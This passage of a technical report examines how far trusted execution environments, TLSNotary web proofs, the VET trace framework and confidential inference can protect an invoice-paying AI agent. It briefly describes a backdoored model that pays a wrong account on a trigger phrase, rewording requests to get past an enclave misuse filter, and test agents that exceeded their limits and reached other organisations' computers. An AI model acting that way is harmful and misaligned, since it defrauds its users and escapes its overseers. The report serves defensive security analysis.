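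All the measurements predate the providers' fixes. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October 2025, while some other providers declined or never replied. In the researchers' tests on versions of GPT-4o mini, each defence reduced the classifier's score only a little:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece of the reply | 97.5% | 92.9% |
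| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most other models. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think the random text Microsoft adopted probably makes current attacks impractical, though better classifiers could change that.

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots, which gives an observer more to analyze. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded groups of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, coding and contract analysis. Using only the size and timing of the traffic, a classifier identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Traffic from a single agent in the group was still enough to identify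 the task. In separate tests with ordinary prompts, classifiers identified the model, out of ten, with 97.7% accuracy and the prompt's category, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers ran open models on their own server, and the classifier only had to choose from a list of options it had seen in training. A real host would face unfamiliar tasks and a noisier network. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that traffic between users and agents also carries recognisable fingerprints and can expose sensitive details about the users.

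The host of a TEE can see the addresses the agent contacts, which Pouryousef and colleagues did not let their attacker see. It may see a long message go to the model provider, then a connection to a search service, then one to the bank. *ANT* (2026) pairs this kind of traffic with a record of what the agent was doing at the time, so researchers can test how well an observer can identify each stage. The invoice agent's host could probably tell when the firm pays its bills and roughly how many invoices it processes, but it would not learn the suppliers' names or bank details this way.

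An attested router hides the text of requests and replies from the host, but not the traffic patterns. Xie and colleagues list what their design reveals to the host, including the length and timing of each request and reply, the provider's address, any retries and the number of tokens used. The agent's developer can reduce the leak by turning off streaming, so that the host sees one long reply instead of a series of small ones. The agent can also pad its prompts to a standard length and run at fixed times. A payment agent can tolerate the delays these measures cause more easily than a chatbot can.

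### When trusting the provider is reasonable

A firm that calls an official API knows which company receives its data and has a contract with it. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who didn't clearly disclose their identities ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs they studied, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished their paper. A customer has little chance of enforcing a promise to delete its data against an operator it can't identify.

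A contract deters only breaches that somebody might discover. Outside auditors can help because they can inspect access logs and deletion procedures that customers never see. But an audit covers particular controls over a particular period and gives the firm no evidence about an individual reply. If the developer is the provider's only contractual customer, the firm has to make sure that its agreement with the developer covers the invoices.

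Reputation protects customers better against theft than against secret cost-cutting. A large provider that redirected a supplier's payment would risk its whole business for a small sum, and the supplier would complain. But running a quantised model at busy times saves money on every request, is hard to detect and has an innocent explanation. Neither contracts nor reputation protects the firm from a court order that the provider has to obey.

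Many of the strongest models are available only through an API, and an agent running a weaker model inside its TEE may misread more invoices. Those mistakes could easily cost an ordinary firm more than the small risk of a well-known provider tampering with its payments. Confidential inference, covered later, would avoid the choice between a weaker model and trusting the provider, if a provider offers it for a good enough model.

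Some of the provider's access is useful to customers and the public. Providers examine prompts to find people who use their models for fraud or hacking, and they may notice when a thief uses a stolen API key. A provider that can't read prompts has to rely on cruder signs, such as a sudden increase in requests.

The firm can also reduce how much it has to trust the provider. The measured code can replace suppliers' names and account numbers with placeholders before it sends the provider an invoice, and look up the real account only after the reply arrives. The provider then can't read the account numbers or supply a false one. The code can also compare the amount in each tool call with the amount on the invoice and block the payment if they differ.

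These measures work because an invoice has a few fields that ordinary code can check. But an agent that advises a whistleblower has to send the model the whistleblower's story, which may identify them even with the names removed. A provider's good reputation does little to protect the whistleblower if a court can order the provider to hand over the conversation.

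## Proving what an outside model's API returned

Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier $9,000 and the firm's auditor later asks why. The host shows the auditor a log in which the model's reply names that supplier and amount. The auditor can't inspect the provider's computers, but evidence can settle the narrower question of whether the provider's server sent this reply or the host invented or edited it.

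An encrypted TLS connection doesn't by itself prove what the API returned, because the server never signs the text. The client and server share the secret keys that encrypt messages and compute the checksums used to detect tampering. As TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, the client can therefore change a reply afterwards and compute a new checksum that matches. If the orchestration code runs on an ordinary server, the host has these keys and can forge any reply.

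The remedy is to include another party in the live connection, either a relay in a TEE or a notary. An agent that already runs in a TEE can itself attest to a hash of the reply, as described earlier. It may still benefit from a notary, because the notary's evidence doesn't depend on the agent's hardware.

### Through a TEE proxy

A TEE proxy forwards requests to an outside server and attests to what it exchanged. A typical call works as follows.

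1. The agent checks the proxy's attestation document and encrypts its request, including its API key, with the public key in that document.
2. The proxy decrypts the request, opens a TLS connection to the provider and checks the server's certificate.
3. The proxy sends the request and receives the reply. Both are readable inside the TEE.
4. The proxy signs the server's name, the request and the reply, then returns the reply and the signature to the agent.
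5. The verifier checks the proxy's attestation document and measurement, then the signature.

The provider doesn't have to change anything. The proxy's host sees only encrypted traffic as long as the hardware works, but anyone who breaks into the TEE can read the prompt and steal the API key.

Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, recently switched to this method to verify its users' payments. According to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026), the change cut verification time from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary says it is not a neutral party, since it develops a rival method. It accepts that the enclave makes a false confirmation harder to sign, because Peer alone used to hold the signing key. But it objects that the change weakens privacy. Peer's enclave now decrypts users' login credentials, which used to go only to the payment service,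 so a forged attestation document could expose them.

### Through a web proof

A web proof does not give the intermediary readable text. TLSNotary, an open-source tool from an Ethereum Foundation lab, has offered such proofs in various forms since its first release in June 2014 (TLSNotary, 2025). In the standard mode, the agent's host and the notary perform these steps.

1. The host and the notary prepare a joint computation. For a 1 KB request, the host uploads about 30 MB of data to the notary.
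2. The host connects to the provider. The host and the notary compute the session key together, and TLSNotary specifies that each receives only a share of it.
3. They use their shares to encrypt the request and process the reply. Only the host learns the text.
4. The notary signs commitments to the data and to the server's identity. A commitment is a value that fixes some data without revealing it.
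5. The host shows the verifier parts of the exchange and hides others, such as the API key. A zero-knowledge proof confirms that the visible parts match the commitment.
6. The verifier checks the notary's signature and the server's certificate, then reads the visible text.

The host can't forge a reply alone because it never has the whole key. The provider sees an ordinary connection. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) points out that the provider doesn't have to change its server or give permission. The notary learns the time of the session, the length of the messages, the number of round trips and the encryption method.

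In April 2026, TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) announced a faster alternative, in which the notary forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. This time the host holds the whole session key, and afterwards it proves in zero knowledge that its key fits the traffic the notary recorded. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), a 1 KB request with a 2 KB reply took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds in proxy mode and 3.6 to 14.5 seconds in the standard mode, depending on the network.

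In the faster mode, a host that could intercept traffic between the notary and the provider could let the real server complete the opening handshake and then insert its own replies, because the host has the key. The table compares what each method reveals and requires.

| | TEE proxy | Web proof, standard mode | Web proof, proxy mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the intermediary handles | Readable text and API key, inside the TEE | Encrypted text | Encrypted text |
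| Does it know which server the agent calls? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whose address the provider sees | The proxy's | The host's | The notary's |
| What the verifier relies on | The TEE hardware and the proxy's code | The notary | The notary and its network path to the provider |

The provider reads the whole prompt under every method.

### VET and the agent identity document

A proof of one reply covers only a small part of what an agent does when it makes dozens of calls. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine proofs of individual calls into a proof about the whole agent. VET stands for Verifiable Execution Traces, where a trace is the record of everything the model wrote, each tool call it made and each result it received. The paper assumes that the host is malicious and runs the orchestration code on an ordinary server.

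The verifier starts from an agent identity document, which lists the model and every tool with the information needed to check their proofs. The model's entry gives its name, its API address, the TLSNotary version and the notary's public key. It also gives the hashes of two small programs, one that turns the agent's text into a web request and one that extracts the answer from the response. The hash of the whole document is the agent's ID, so replacing the notary, for example, creates a different agent.

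To authenticate an output, the verifier checks the proof for every step and confirms that each request and response fits the two programs. It also checks that the steps are consistent with each other. For example, if a price service returned $40, the next request to the model must contain $40. Finally, the verifier looks for the disputed output in the trace.

Hiding part of a request weakens this check. If the developer treats the standing instructions as a trade secret, the verifier can't read them. TLSNotary can prove the hash of a hidden passage, but with that the host could show only that the instructions never changed.

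Grigor and colleagues prove a composition theorem about the strength of the combined proof. Let Adv_Core be the class of attackers that the model's proof resists, and Adv_t the class that the proof for tool t resists. The agent's proof is then sound against

Adv_A = Adv_Core ∩ ⋂ Adv_t, taken over all the agent's tools t.

The whole trace is therefore secure only against attackers whom every component's proof resists. If the steps join up and the verifier still accepts a false output, at least one component proof must be forged, which contradicts the assumption that each component's proof is sound. If an attacker can forge each of a trace's n proofs with probability at most ε, the chance that the verifier accepts a false output is at most nε. With sound cryptography, ε is so small that the added risk hardly matters.

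The choice of which attackers to defend against matters much more. Suppose an agent gets prices through a TEE proxy and model replies through a web proof. Someone with a memory-bus device may be able to forge the prices, and someone who has bribed the notary can forge the replies, so the combined proof resists neither attacker.

### Which server answered, and which model ran

VET assumes that every outside service behaves as specified and doesn't collude with the host. The proof therefore establishes which server answered but not which model it ran, and it doesn't protect against the provider's powers described in the previous section. The model's name in the identity document shows only which model the agent should request.

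The paper's sample identity document lists GPT-4o at OpenAI's address, but the researchers accessed the model through another company, RedPill, for their measurements. A web proof of those calls shows only that RedPill's server answered, and anyone checking the proof has to trust RedPill that the text came from OpenAI's model.

*AEX* (2026) proposes that the API provider sign a statement covering each request and its complete output. Customers could then prove to outsiders what the API returned without using a notary or proxy. The design also covers trusted intermediaries that alter a request on the way. But providers would have to adopt it, and outsiders would still have to trust the signer about which model ran.

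### How much time the proofs add

Grigor and colleagues timed a 500-byte request with a 1 KB reply on five models. For web proofs, they also timed the 32nd message of a conversation. The figures in brackets are multiples of the direct call's time.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,180 ms | 2,290 ms (1.05) | 3,300 ms (1.51) | 7,300 ms (3.35) |
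| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,590 ms | 4,680 ms (1.02) | 5,340 ms (1.16) | 8,860 ms (1.93) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,800 ms | 1,970 ms (1.09) | 2,460 ms (1.37) | 6,610 ms (3.67) |
| Mistral 8B | 901 ms | 1,060 ms (1.18) | 1,590 ms (1.77) | 6,030 ms (6.70) |
| Mistral 3B | 753 ms | 756 ms (1.00) | 1,330 ms (1.77) | 5,940 ms (7.89) |

Web proofs get slower as a conversation grows because the agent resends the whole conversation with each request. At these message sizes, the 32nd request is about 47 KB. TLSNotary estimates that, after an upgrade planned for 2025, each session will need a fixed 25 MB of extra traffic, plus about 10 MB for every kilobyte sent and 40 KB for every kilobyte received. A 47 KB request would therefore add roughly 500 MB, which would take under a second to transfer on the researchers' 5 Gbit/s connections but about 80 seconds at 50 Mbit/s.

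A single long notarised connection ran out of capacity after six messages. The researchers limited the delay by opening a new connection for each message and preparing the next, larger one while the model was still replying. But a fast model finishes replying before the next connection is ready, so the agent has to wait. By the 32nd message, web proofs added between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds on every model, which is a large increase relative to the model's response time only when the model is fast.

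The paper's main claim is that web proofs typically take less than three times as long as direct calls. This holds for all five models at the first message, but only for Claude Sonnet at the 32nd. The claim is more accurate as an average over a whole session, since Claude Haiku averaged 4.2 seconds per message over 32 messages, 2.3 times as long as its direct call. The multiples for later messages are somewhat too high because they compare a long conversation with a direct call that carried only one short message.

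A five-second delay wouldn't matter to the invoice agent, but the size limit might. The researchers' own notary accepted 64 KB in each direction per session, and a batch of long invoices could exceed that in the first request. Grigor and colleagues suggest periodically replacing older messages with a summary. The summary would need its own proof, because otherwise the host could use it to rewrite the conversation.

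Later versions of TLSNotary may reduce the delay. Proxy mode avoids the large upload, though Grigor and colleagues ran their tests before it was available. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) describes another shortcut, which keeps the overhead the same however long the reply is, if the host reveals the entire reply. It doesn't help with long requests that contain an API key, because the key must stay hidden, and hiding even one byte rules out the shortcut for everything sent in that direction.

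The software is also still changing. TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)* reports that the project has shut down its public notary, which was one of those used in the VET tests, so developers now have to run a notary themselves or find someone who will. TLSNotary works only with TLS 1.2, and *TLSNotary*, a roadmap from the Ethereum lab PSE, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused. If a provider stopped accepting TLS 1.2, TLSNotary could not be used to prove what its API returned.

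### A trading agent that combines both methods

Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, to test VET. It collects cryptocurrency prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from the betting site Polymarket, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade, and places orders on the CoW Swap exchange. Each decision comes with a trace, so anyone can check that it came from the agent described in the identity document.

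The price and sentiment data are public, so VeriTrade fetches them through a TEE proxy. Calls to Claude carry an API key and possibly private prompts, so VeriTrade uses web proofs for those. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with web proofs, and 4.2 seconds when the Claude calls also went through a TEE proxy. The researchers considered the extra 1.6 seconds acceptable for an agent that trades only periodically.

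The theorem applies here. An attacker who broke into the TEE proxy could report a false price, and the genuine model would then recommend a bad trade with a valid web proof attached. The traces are also mainly for auditing. To block a false trade, the exchange or the wallet would have to reject orders without a valid trace.

### Proving the computation itself

A cryptographic proof of inference would close the gap that VET leaves. It shows that a particular set of model weights produced a reply, so it would expose a substituted model. The provider has to create the proof because it holds the weights. It also has to publish a commitment to the weights that customers can compare across replies.

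VET's comparison makes such proofs look less practical than they may be, because its timing comes from EZKL, a general-purpose tool that handles large networks badly. VET reports about 15 seconds for a proof of LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with only 61,000 parameters, and states that the technique works only for models up to about the size of GPT-2. In *NanoZK* (2026), EZKL took about 19 seconds for part of one very small layer and ran out of memory on anything larger.

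*DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a specialised system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. It also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days, assuming a separate pass for every token. A prover can instead wait for the finished reply and prove its tokens together. Figures in *Sable* (2026) imply that zkLLM then needs about 0.4 seconds per token.

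Sable needs about 0.02 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion parameters. Part of the gain comes from a faster graphics processor. Sable doesn't yet keep the weights secret, which a company with a closed model would insist on. A rival system, FlashProve, does keep them secret, using zero-knowledge proofs, and takes a similar amount of time per active parameter. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of a model's layers, and its largest test was a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters.

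*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that proving takes 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token and verification takes milliseconds to seconds. A request and reply totalling 2,000 tokens would take between 40 seconds and half an hour to prove. Where developers also reported the time without a proof, proving was 24 to about 1,000 times slower. Proving every call to a busy API still takes too much computation, but a provider could do it for occasional audits or very large payments.

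Checks that need less computation give up some certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the model's internal values and then reveals a few of them. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of the same kind of model. The method's security depends on an assumption about how internal values differ between models, which the paper supports with experiments.

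### Dishonest notaries, old proofs and unwanted replies

A notary that colludes with the host can invent an entire conversation, because together they hold the whole key. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that a web proof is fully convincing only to the party that took part in the connection. The invoice firm could act as its own notary if its computer were online for every call. The firm would then not have to trust an outside notary, but its auditor would have to trust the firm.

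TLSNotary also suggests requiring signatures from several independent notaries. That works for a bank balance, which is the same each time the agent asks. The wording of a model's reply usually changes between calls, so notaries that each witnessed a separate call could rarely confirm the same text. Grigor and colleagues propose splitting one notary's role among several organisations, which would solve this, but TLSNotary wrote in June 2026 that such a notary was not yet practical. *Collusion-Minimized TLS Attestation Protocol for Decentralized Applications* (Şen, Osmanoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another protocol to limit collusion.

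A more practical option is to run the notary in a TEE. In the VET tests, this lengthened a 32-message session from 136 to 152 seconds. A bribed operator would then have to defeat the hardware to sign false transcripts. Even then, the operator couldn't read the prompts, which is an advantage over a TEE proxy.

VET doesn't prevent a host from presenting an old proof as new. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or public random numbers. When the verifier is available in advance, it could also send a nonce for the agent to include in its request to the model.

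VET also doesn't stop the host from choosing among genuine replies. Suppose a model recommends buying a certain token in one reply out of ten. A host that owns the token can ask the same question 22 times, which gives it a 90% chance of getting the recommendation at least once, and publish only that reply, with a valid and fresh proof. The host can also wait to ask until market prices make the answer it wants more likely. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe an agent free from such influence as a goal they haven't reached.

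Running the orchestration code in a TEE would help, because the measured code could send each request once and accept whatever response came back. The host could still use the rollback attack described earlier to make the code send a request again, unless the agent, before receiving each response, recorded the request somewhere the host couldn't erase it.

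## Running the model itself inside a trusted execution environment

A web proof shows the invoice firm which server answered, but the company running that server can still read every invoice. Confidential inference removes this access by running the model in a TEE. A company still operates the machines, but the prompt and reply can be read only inside the attested TEE.

Computing directly on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it is far too slow for an agent. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for confidential inference, reports that THOR, a system that computes on encrypted data, generates about 0.2 tokens per second. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take more than 40 minutes.

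### The path of a prompt

*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes a chat protocol they built at Stanford for a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. If the invoice agent used it, each request would travel as follows.

1. The agent generates a fresh key pair and agrees on a shared secret with the enclave on the server's main processor (CPU).
2. Before sending any data, it requests attestation documents from the CPU and the GPU. It checks that both are genuine and in confidential mode, and compares the virtual machine's measurement with the published value.
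3. The agent encrypts and signs the prompt, and adds a counter so that nobody can replay it.
4. The CPU enclave decrypts the prompt and splits it into tokens. It encrypts the data again and sends it to the GPU over a link that the host could tap.
5. The GPU decrypts the data, runs the model and returns the encrypted result to the CPU enclave.
6. The enclave encrypts and signs the reply, which only the agent can decrypt.

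The key from step 1 has to be tied to the documents in step 2, as with the invoice agent's own channel. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's maker, Anthropic, does this by having the client encrypt with a public key from the attestation document.

The Stanford demonstration doesn't fully provide the protocol's intended guarantees. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose virtual machine code is closed-source, so users still had to trust Microsoft. An attacker who can forge attestation documents, as in TEE.fail, can also get a fake server past step 2.

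If the invoice agent's own code also runs in a TEE, each invoice goes from one attested program to another, and no company in between can read it. This protection covers only the model call. Forough and colleagues classify findings about confidential inference as only partly transferable to agents, because those findings don't cover an agent's long-term memory, its actions or its interactions with other agents.

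### Two ways to include the GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for bringing an accelerator, a GPU or another chip built for running models, inside the protected boundary.

In the native design, the accelerator has its own confidential mode. It decrypts data itself, turns off debugging features that could expose it, and signs its own attestation document. In the stricter version, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, so the CPU forwards data it can't read and needs no TEE. In the other version, which the Stanford protocol uses, software on the CPU handles the readable prompt, so it must run in its own TEE.

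The bridged design works with accelerators that have no confidential mode. The CPU's hardware or the hypervisor lets only the CPU enclave access the accelerator. The paper calls this design "not airtight" because data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. A simpler variant treats the whole virtual machine as the TEE, which puts an attached accelerator inside the boundary, but also the operating system and its services.

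The paper treats the accelerator as a single device and doesn't cover connections between accelerators, but the largest models are spread over many GPUs. The H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its direct links to other GPUs, although Biderman and colleagues write that confidential mode encrypts everything on the chip. An operator who wants to protect a very large model therefore needs newer GPUs or has to rely on the building's security.

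### Protecting prompts and protecting weights

Confidential inference can hide the user's prompts and replies, the model's weights and architecture, or both. A service that advertises a "confidential" model may therefore still read its customers' prompts. This happens when the customer's encrypted connection ends at an ordinary server, which decrypts the prompt and passes it to the enclave.

Hiding the weights lets a company run its model in someone else's data centre without the data centre's owner being able to copy it. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the model arrives encrypted and a key server releases the decryption key after attestation, as with the invoice agent's bank credentials. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* points out that attestation has to let the model's owner check the TEE before releasing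 the weights and let the user check it before sending a prompt.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the decryption key. The first two, also discussed for the bank credentials, are the cloud company's key service and a key server that the model's owner has to build securely. An intruder with administrator rights could edit the key service's access policy. The third option is to generate the key inside the TEE and keep it there, which is difficult for enclaves that have no permanent storage.

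A RAND report on securing model weights, which the paper cites, in effect requires the third option at its two highest security levels, which are meant for models that even the most capable states might try to steal. The report also requires a TEE that resists physical attacks. Current Intel and AMD servers don't appear to meet that standard, given the memory-bus attacks described earlier.

The firm and the model's owner both depend on the program that loads and runs the model, because it handles the invoices and the weights in readable form. The program can be public because it contains no secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic would accept source code that only the model owner and the cloud company can read, but the firm would then have to trust them about how the program handles its invoices. If the code is open source, the firm or an auditor can check. The firm also needs a reproducible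 build, or some other evidence that the running program matches the source.

### How much speed it costs

A GPU in confidential mode computes on unencrypted data, so its calculations run at normal speed. The delay comes from encrypting everything that passes between the CPU and the GPU, including each instruction to start a calculation. A large model spends longer on each calculation, so this fixed delay adds proportionally less to the total time. Biderman and colleagues timed models of three sizes on an H100, with and without confidential mode.

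| Model size | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Batches of 4 to 16 requests | About 28.5% slower |
| 8 billion parameters | Batches of 4 to 16 requests | About 4.6% slower |
| 3 billion parameters | Average over all batch sizes, 256-token prompts | 22% loss of throughput |
| 32 billion parameters | Average over all batch sizes, 256-token prompts | 0.3% loss of throughput |
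| 32 billion parameters | Prompts of about 8,000 tokens | Under 1% more delay |

Encrypting the messages between client and server added only milliseconds. Checking the attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat, but an agent could do this check once for dozens of calls. Overhead rose significantly when the GPU processed 32 or more requests at once, which is how providers often handle work that isn't urgent.

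The invoice agent suits this arrangement well, because it sends long prompts and would probably need a large model. But the researchers conclude that the overhead is negligible for every model above 10 billion parameters after testing only one model that large. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model occupies about 64 GB and fits on one H100, so the test didn't include traffic between GPUs. The figures also can't be applied to NVIDIA's later Blackwell GPUs, which encrypt more.

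### What attestation can prove about secret weights

The program's measurement alone doesn't identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that works with many models, and it receives the weights after launch. To cover the weights, the measured program has to hash them as it loads them and include the hash in the report data or in a register that software can update.

If the provider publishes the hash h = Hash(W) of its secret weights W, customers can check that today's replies come from the same weights as last month's, that every customer gets the same model, and that it is the one an outside auditor tested. Quantising the weights changes their hash, so this check would expose a substitution that the statistical tests described earlier often missed.

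The hash has to cover everything that affects the reply, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing W, either by adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, or by editing the standing instructions. The loader must also never run the provider's files as code, as with the private agent in proof-of-guardrail. Otherwise, a program hidden among the secret files could copy prompts out of the enclave.

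A matching hash doesn't show how the weights behave. A model's developer could train it to behave normally until an invoice contains a particular phrase, and then to recommend paying the wrong account. The hash would stay the same throughout the fraud. In an agent, such a backdoor also threatens privacy, because the model could request a web search containing details from the invoices.

Publishing the weights would help only a little, because nobody can reliably find a hidden behaviour by reading billions of numbers. An attested audit would also miss the backdoor if none of its tests included the trigger phrase.

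### What is on offer

**Open-weight models.** Several companies run models whose weights anyone can download in TEEs, and sell access to them. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* lists models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, OpenAI and others, and states that customers can check each response against an attestation report and a signed receipt. Tinfoil sells an API and a $20-a-month chat service, and promises "provable zero data access". Both companies' APIs use the same request format as OpenAI's, so a developer can switch an agent to either one with few changes.

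*Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry, tests such claims every day. In May 2026 it had 22 entries from four services, and only one entry passed all the automated checks that applied to it. That figure makes the services look worse than they are, because some servers timed out or no longer offered the model. The software also couldn't get any evidence to check from Tinfoil, which did well in a separate manual audit.

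One serious failure occurred at RedPill, the service that the VET researchers used, which offered several Phala models on a development version of the operating system. When a machine started, a script installed a key that let the operator log in to the virtual machine. The TEE measured this script along with everything else, so the attestation was accurate, but a customer who only compared hashes would have accepted a machine with a back door.

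The registry also records a case on 5 May in which a customer's software requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service NEAR AI and was about to get a Qwen model instead. The software detected the mismatch by comparing the two model names. The registry's own results warrant some caution because the Phala software it relies on reads verdicts from NVIDIA and Intel without checking the signatures on those verdicts.

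**Consumer services.** In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute from its own data centres to Google's. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the same requirements apply there, including that servers keep no user data after a request and administrators get no special access. The new servers combine Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, which Google Cloud says protects the startup process. According to NVIDIA, Apple and Google built the models together, using technology behind Google's Gemini.

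Google has a similar service of its own, Private AI Compute, whose privacy guarantees *OpenPcc* considers difficult to verify.

Meta's Private Processing summarises unread WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. In 2026 Meta also used it to launch Incognito Chat, a private mode for its AI assistant. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that the system runs on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

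The security firm Trail of Bits audited Private Processing before its launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that broke the promised privacy, all of which Meta has fixed. Its main lesson is that any input the TEE doesn't measure can become a vulnerability.

As of October 2026, no frontier provider appears to give ordinary API customers an attestation they can check for its closed models. The only evidence is the lack of a public offer, so private arrangements may exist. Anthropic says it is researching and building the technology. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* guesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are both working on such systems.

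One obstacle is the variety of hardware. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* says that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and that Google's don't yet support confidential computing. A provider could limit attestation to requests it sends to NVIDIA machines, but it would then have less freedom to move work between types of chip. Apple's service runs custom models at large scale behind attestation, which suggests that keeping the weights secret isn't the main obstacle.

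For now, the invoice firm can either use an open-weight model and check where its invoices go, or use a closed frontier model and rely on the provider's contract.

### The dispute over encrypted messaging

Critics of these systems mostly object to their use in messaging apps. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) make this objection in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, published in September 2026 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. They start from end-to-end encryption, in which only the participants in a conversation hold the keys. They object to companies presenting TEEs as the solution when AI processing moves to a server, and are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's phone.

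*AI Assistants*, a summary of a research paper on the same conflict, likewise concludes that TEEs and end-to-end encryption are not interchangeable. With end-to-end encryption, the company relays messages it has no key to read, whereas with a TEE, the readable messages are on a computer that the company or its supplier controls. Only the chip and the measured code keep staff from reading them, so if someone finds a flaw in the chip or the code, the messages are exposed.

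Attestation doesn't address consent, so it doesn't help a person whose friend sends their conversation to an AI service for a summary. EFF has demanded that AI features on devices never access encrypted conversations unless the user opts in, and that users can easily turn that access off.

Apple, Google and Meta don't appear to have answered the September post directly. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) had already promised that nobody outside a conversation can read its messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, a favourable commentary, quotes Mark Zuckerberg calling the new mode's privacy "similar to" end-to-end encryption. The commentary also describes Meta's transparency towards outside researchers as still partial.

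Zuckerberg's comparison is fair if the threat is an employee who wants to look at someone's chats, but too strong if it is the company itself deciding, or being ordered, to attack its own servers. The hardware attacks described earlier work on the kind of AMD system that Meta uses.

The critics' argument is weaker for the invoice agent. A WhatsApp user gives up some protection when a server processes messages that no server could read before, but the invoice firm already sends its invoices to a provider that can read all of them. Even an imperfect TEE would be an improvement for the firm.

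### Hiding prompts while watching for misuse

If a TEE hides the prompts, the provider's employees can no longer read suspicious conversations to catch fraud or hacking. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* acknowledges that human review becomes harder and argues that Meta was right to accept this.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* argues that preventing misuse is compatible with preserving privacy. The monitor can run inside the enclave, next to the model. The code passes every prompt and reply through a filter before anything leaves the enclave, much as in proof-of-guardrail. Because this code is measured, customers can check what it does when the filter finds something.

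The difficult decision is what the enclave should then report to the provider. If it only blocks the reply, the customer's privacy is intact, but the provider never learns that someone is trying to misuse the model, and the attacker can keep rewording the request until it gets through.

The enclave could instead report the account and the type of violation, without the text. The provider could then suspend repeat offenders, but it couldn't check whether the filter was right. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is abusive, and the filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of a million conversations, the enclave would report 90 abusive ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. Requiring several reports before a suspension would reduce wrongful suspensions, but it wouldn't protect customers whose normal work repeatedly triggers the filter.

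A third possibility is to release flagged conversations to human reviewers. Customers then have to know what gets flagged. If the filter is a model with secret weights, customers can use its hash to check that it hasn't changed, but not to find out whether it also flags criticism of the government. Publishing the weights would let customers test the filter, but attackers could also use them to practice evading it. An independent auditor could test the secret filter and publish its hash, but customers would then have to trust the auditor too.

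Some misuse can be detected only by comparing activity across many accounts, for example when a fraudster splits a job into harmless-looking requests. In a system like Apple's, which keeps no data after a request, a monitor could only examine each request separately. Keeping earlier conversations for the monitor to compare would give the enclave a growing store of private data to protect.

Customers can partly solve the problem of false reports themselves. If a filter mistook the invoice agent's payments for fraud, the provider might suspend the account while bills were due. The firm could then send the provider the flagged conversation, with an attested hash to prove the text is genuine, and keep all its other invoices private.

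## Tools and internet access: what protection remains

Suppose the invoice agent and its model both run in TEEs, so neither the host nor a model provider can read the invoices. The agent still has to look up suppliers, answer their emails and send instructions to the bank. Each of these tasks connects the protected area to people the firm doesn't know.

A TEE protects the agent from its host, but not from the text it reads, and it doesn't protect other people from the agent. An outsider can still influence the agent through the web pages and emails it reads as part of its job. NVIDIA's list of what its confidential containers don't cover includes network connections, outside storage and flaws in the application.

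Isolation can also make a harmful agent harder to notice. The host can cut off the agent's connection but can't read the agent's memory to see what it is doing. NVIDIA notes that companies running the machines can't be sure a customer's software is harmless. In 2026, agents being tested at AI companies went beyond their intended limits and reached other organisations' computers. A TEE around those agents would not have protected the organisations.

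### Adding one capability at a time

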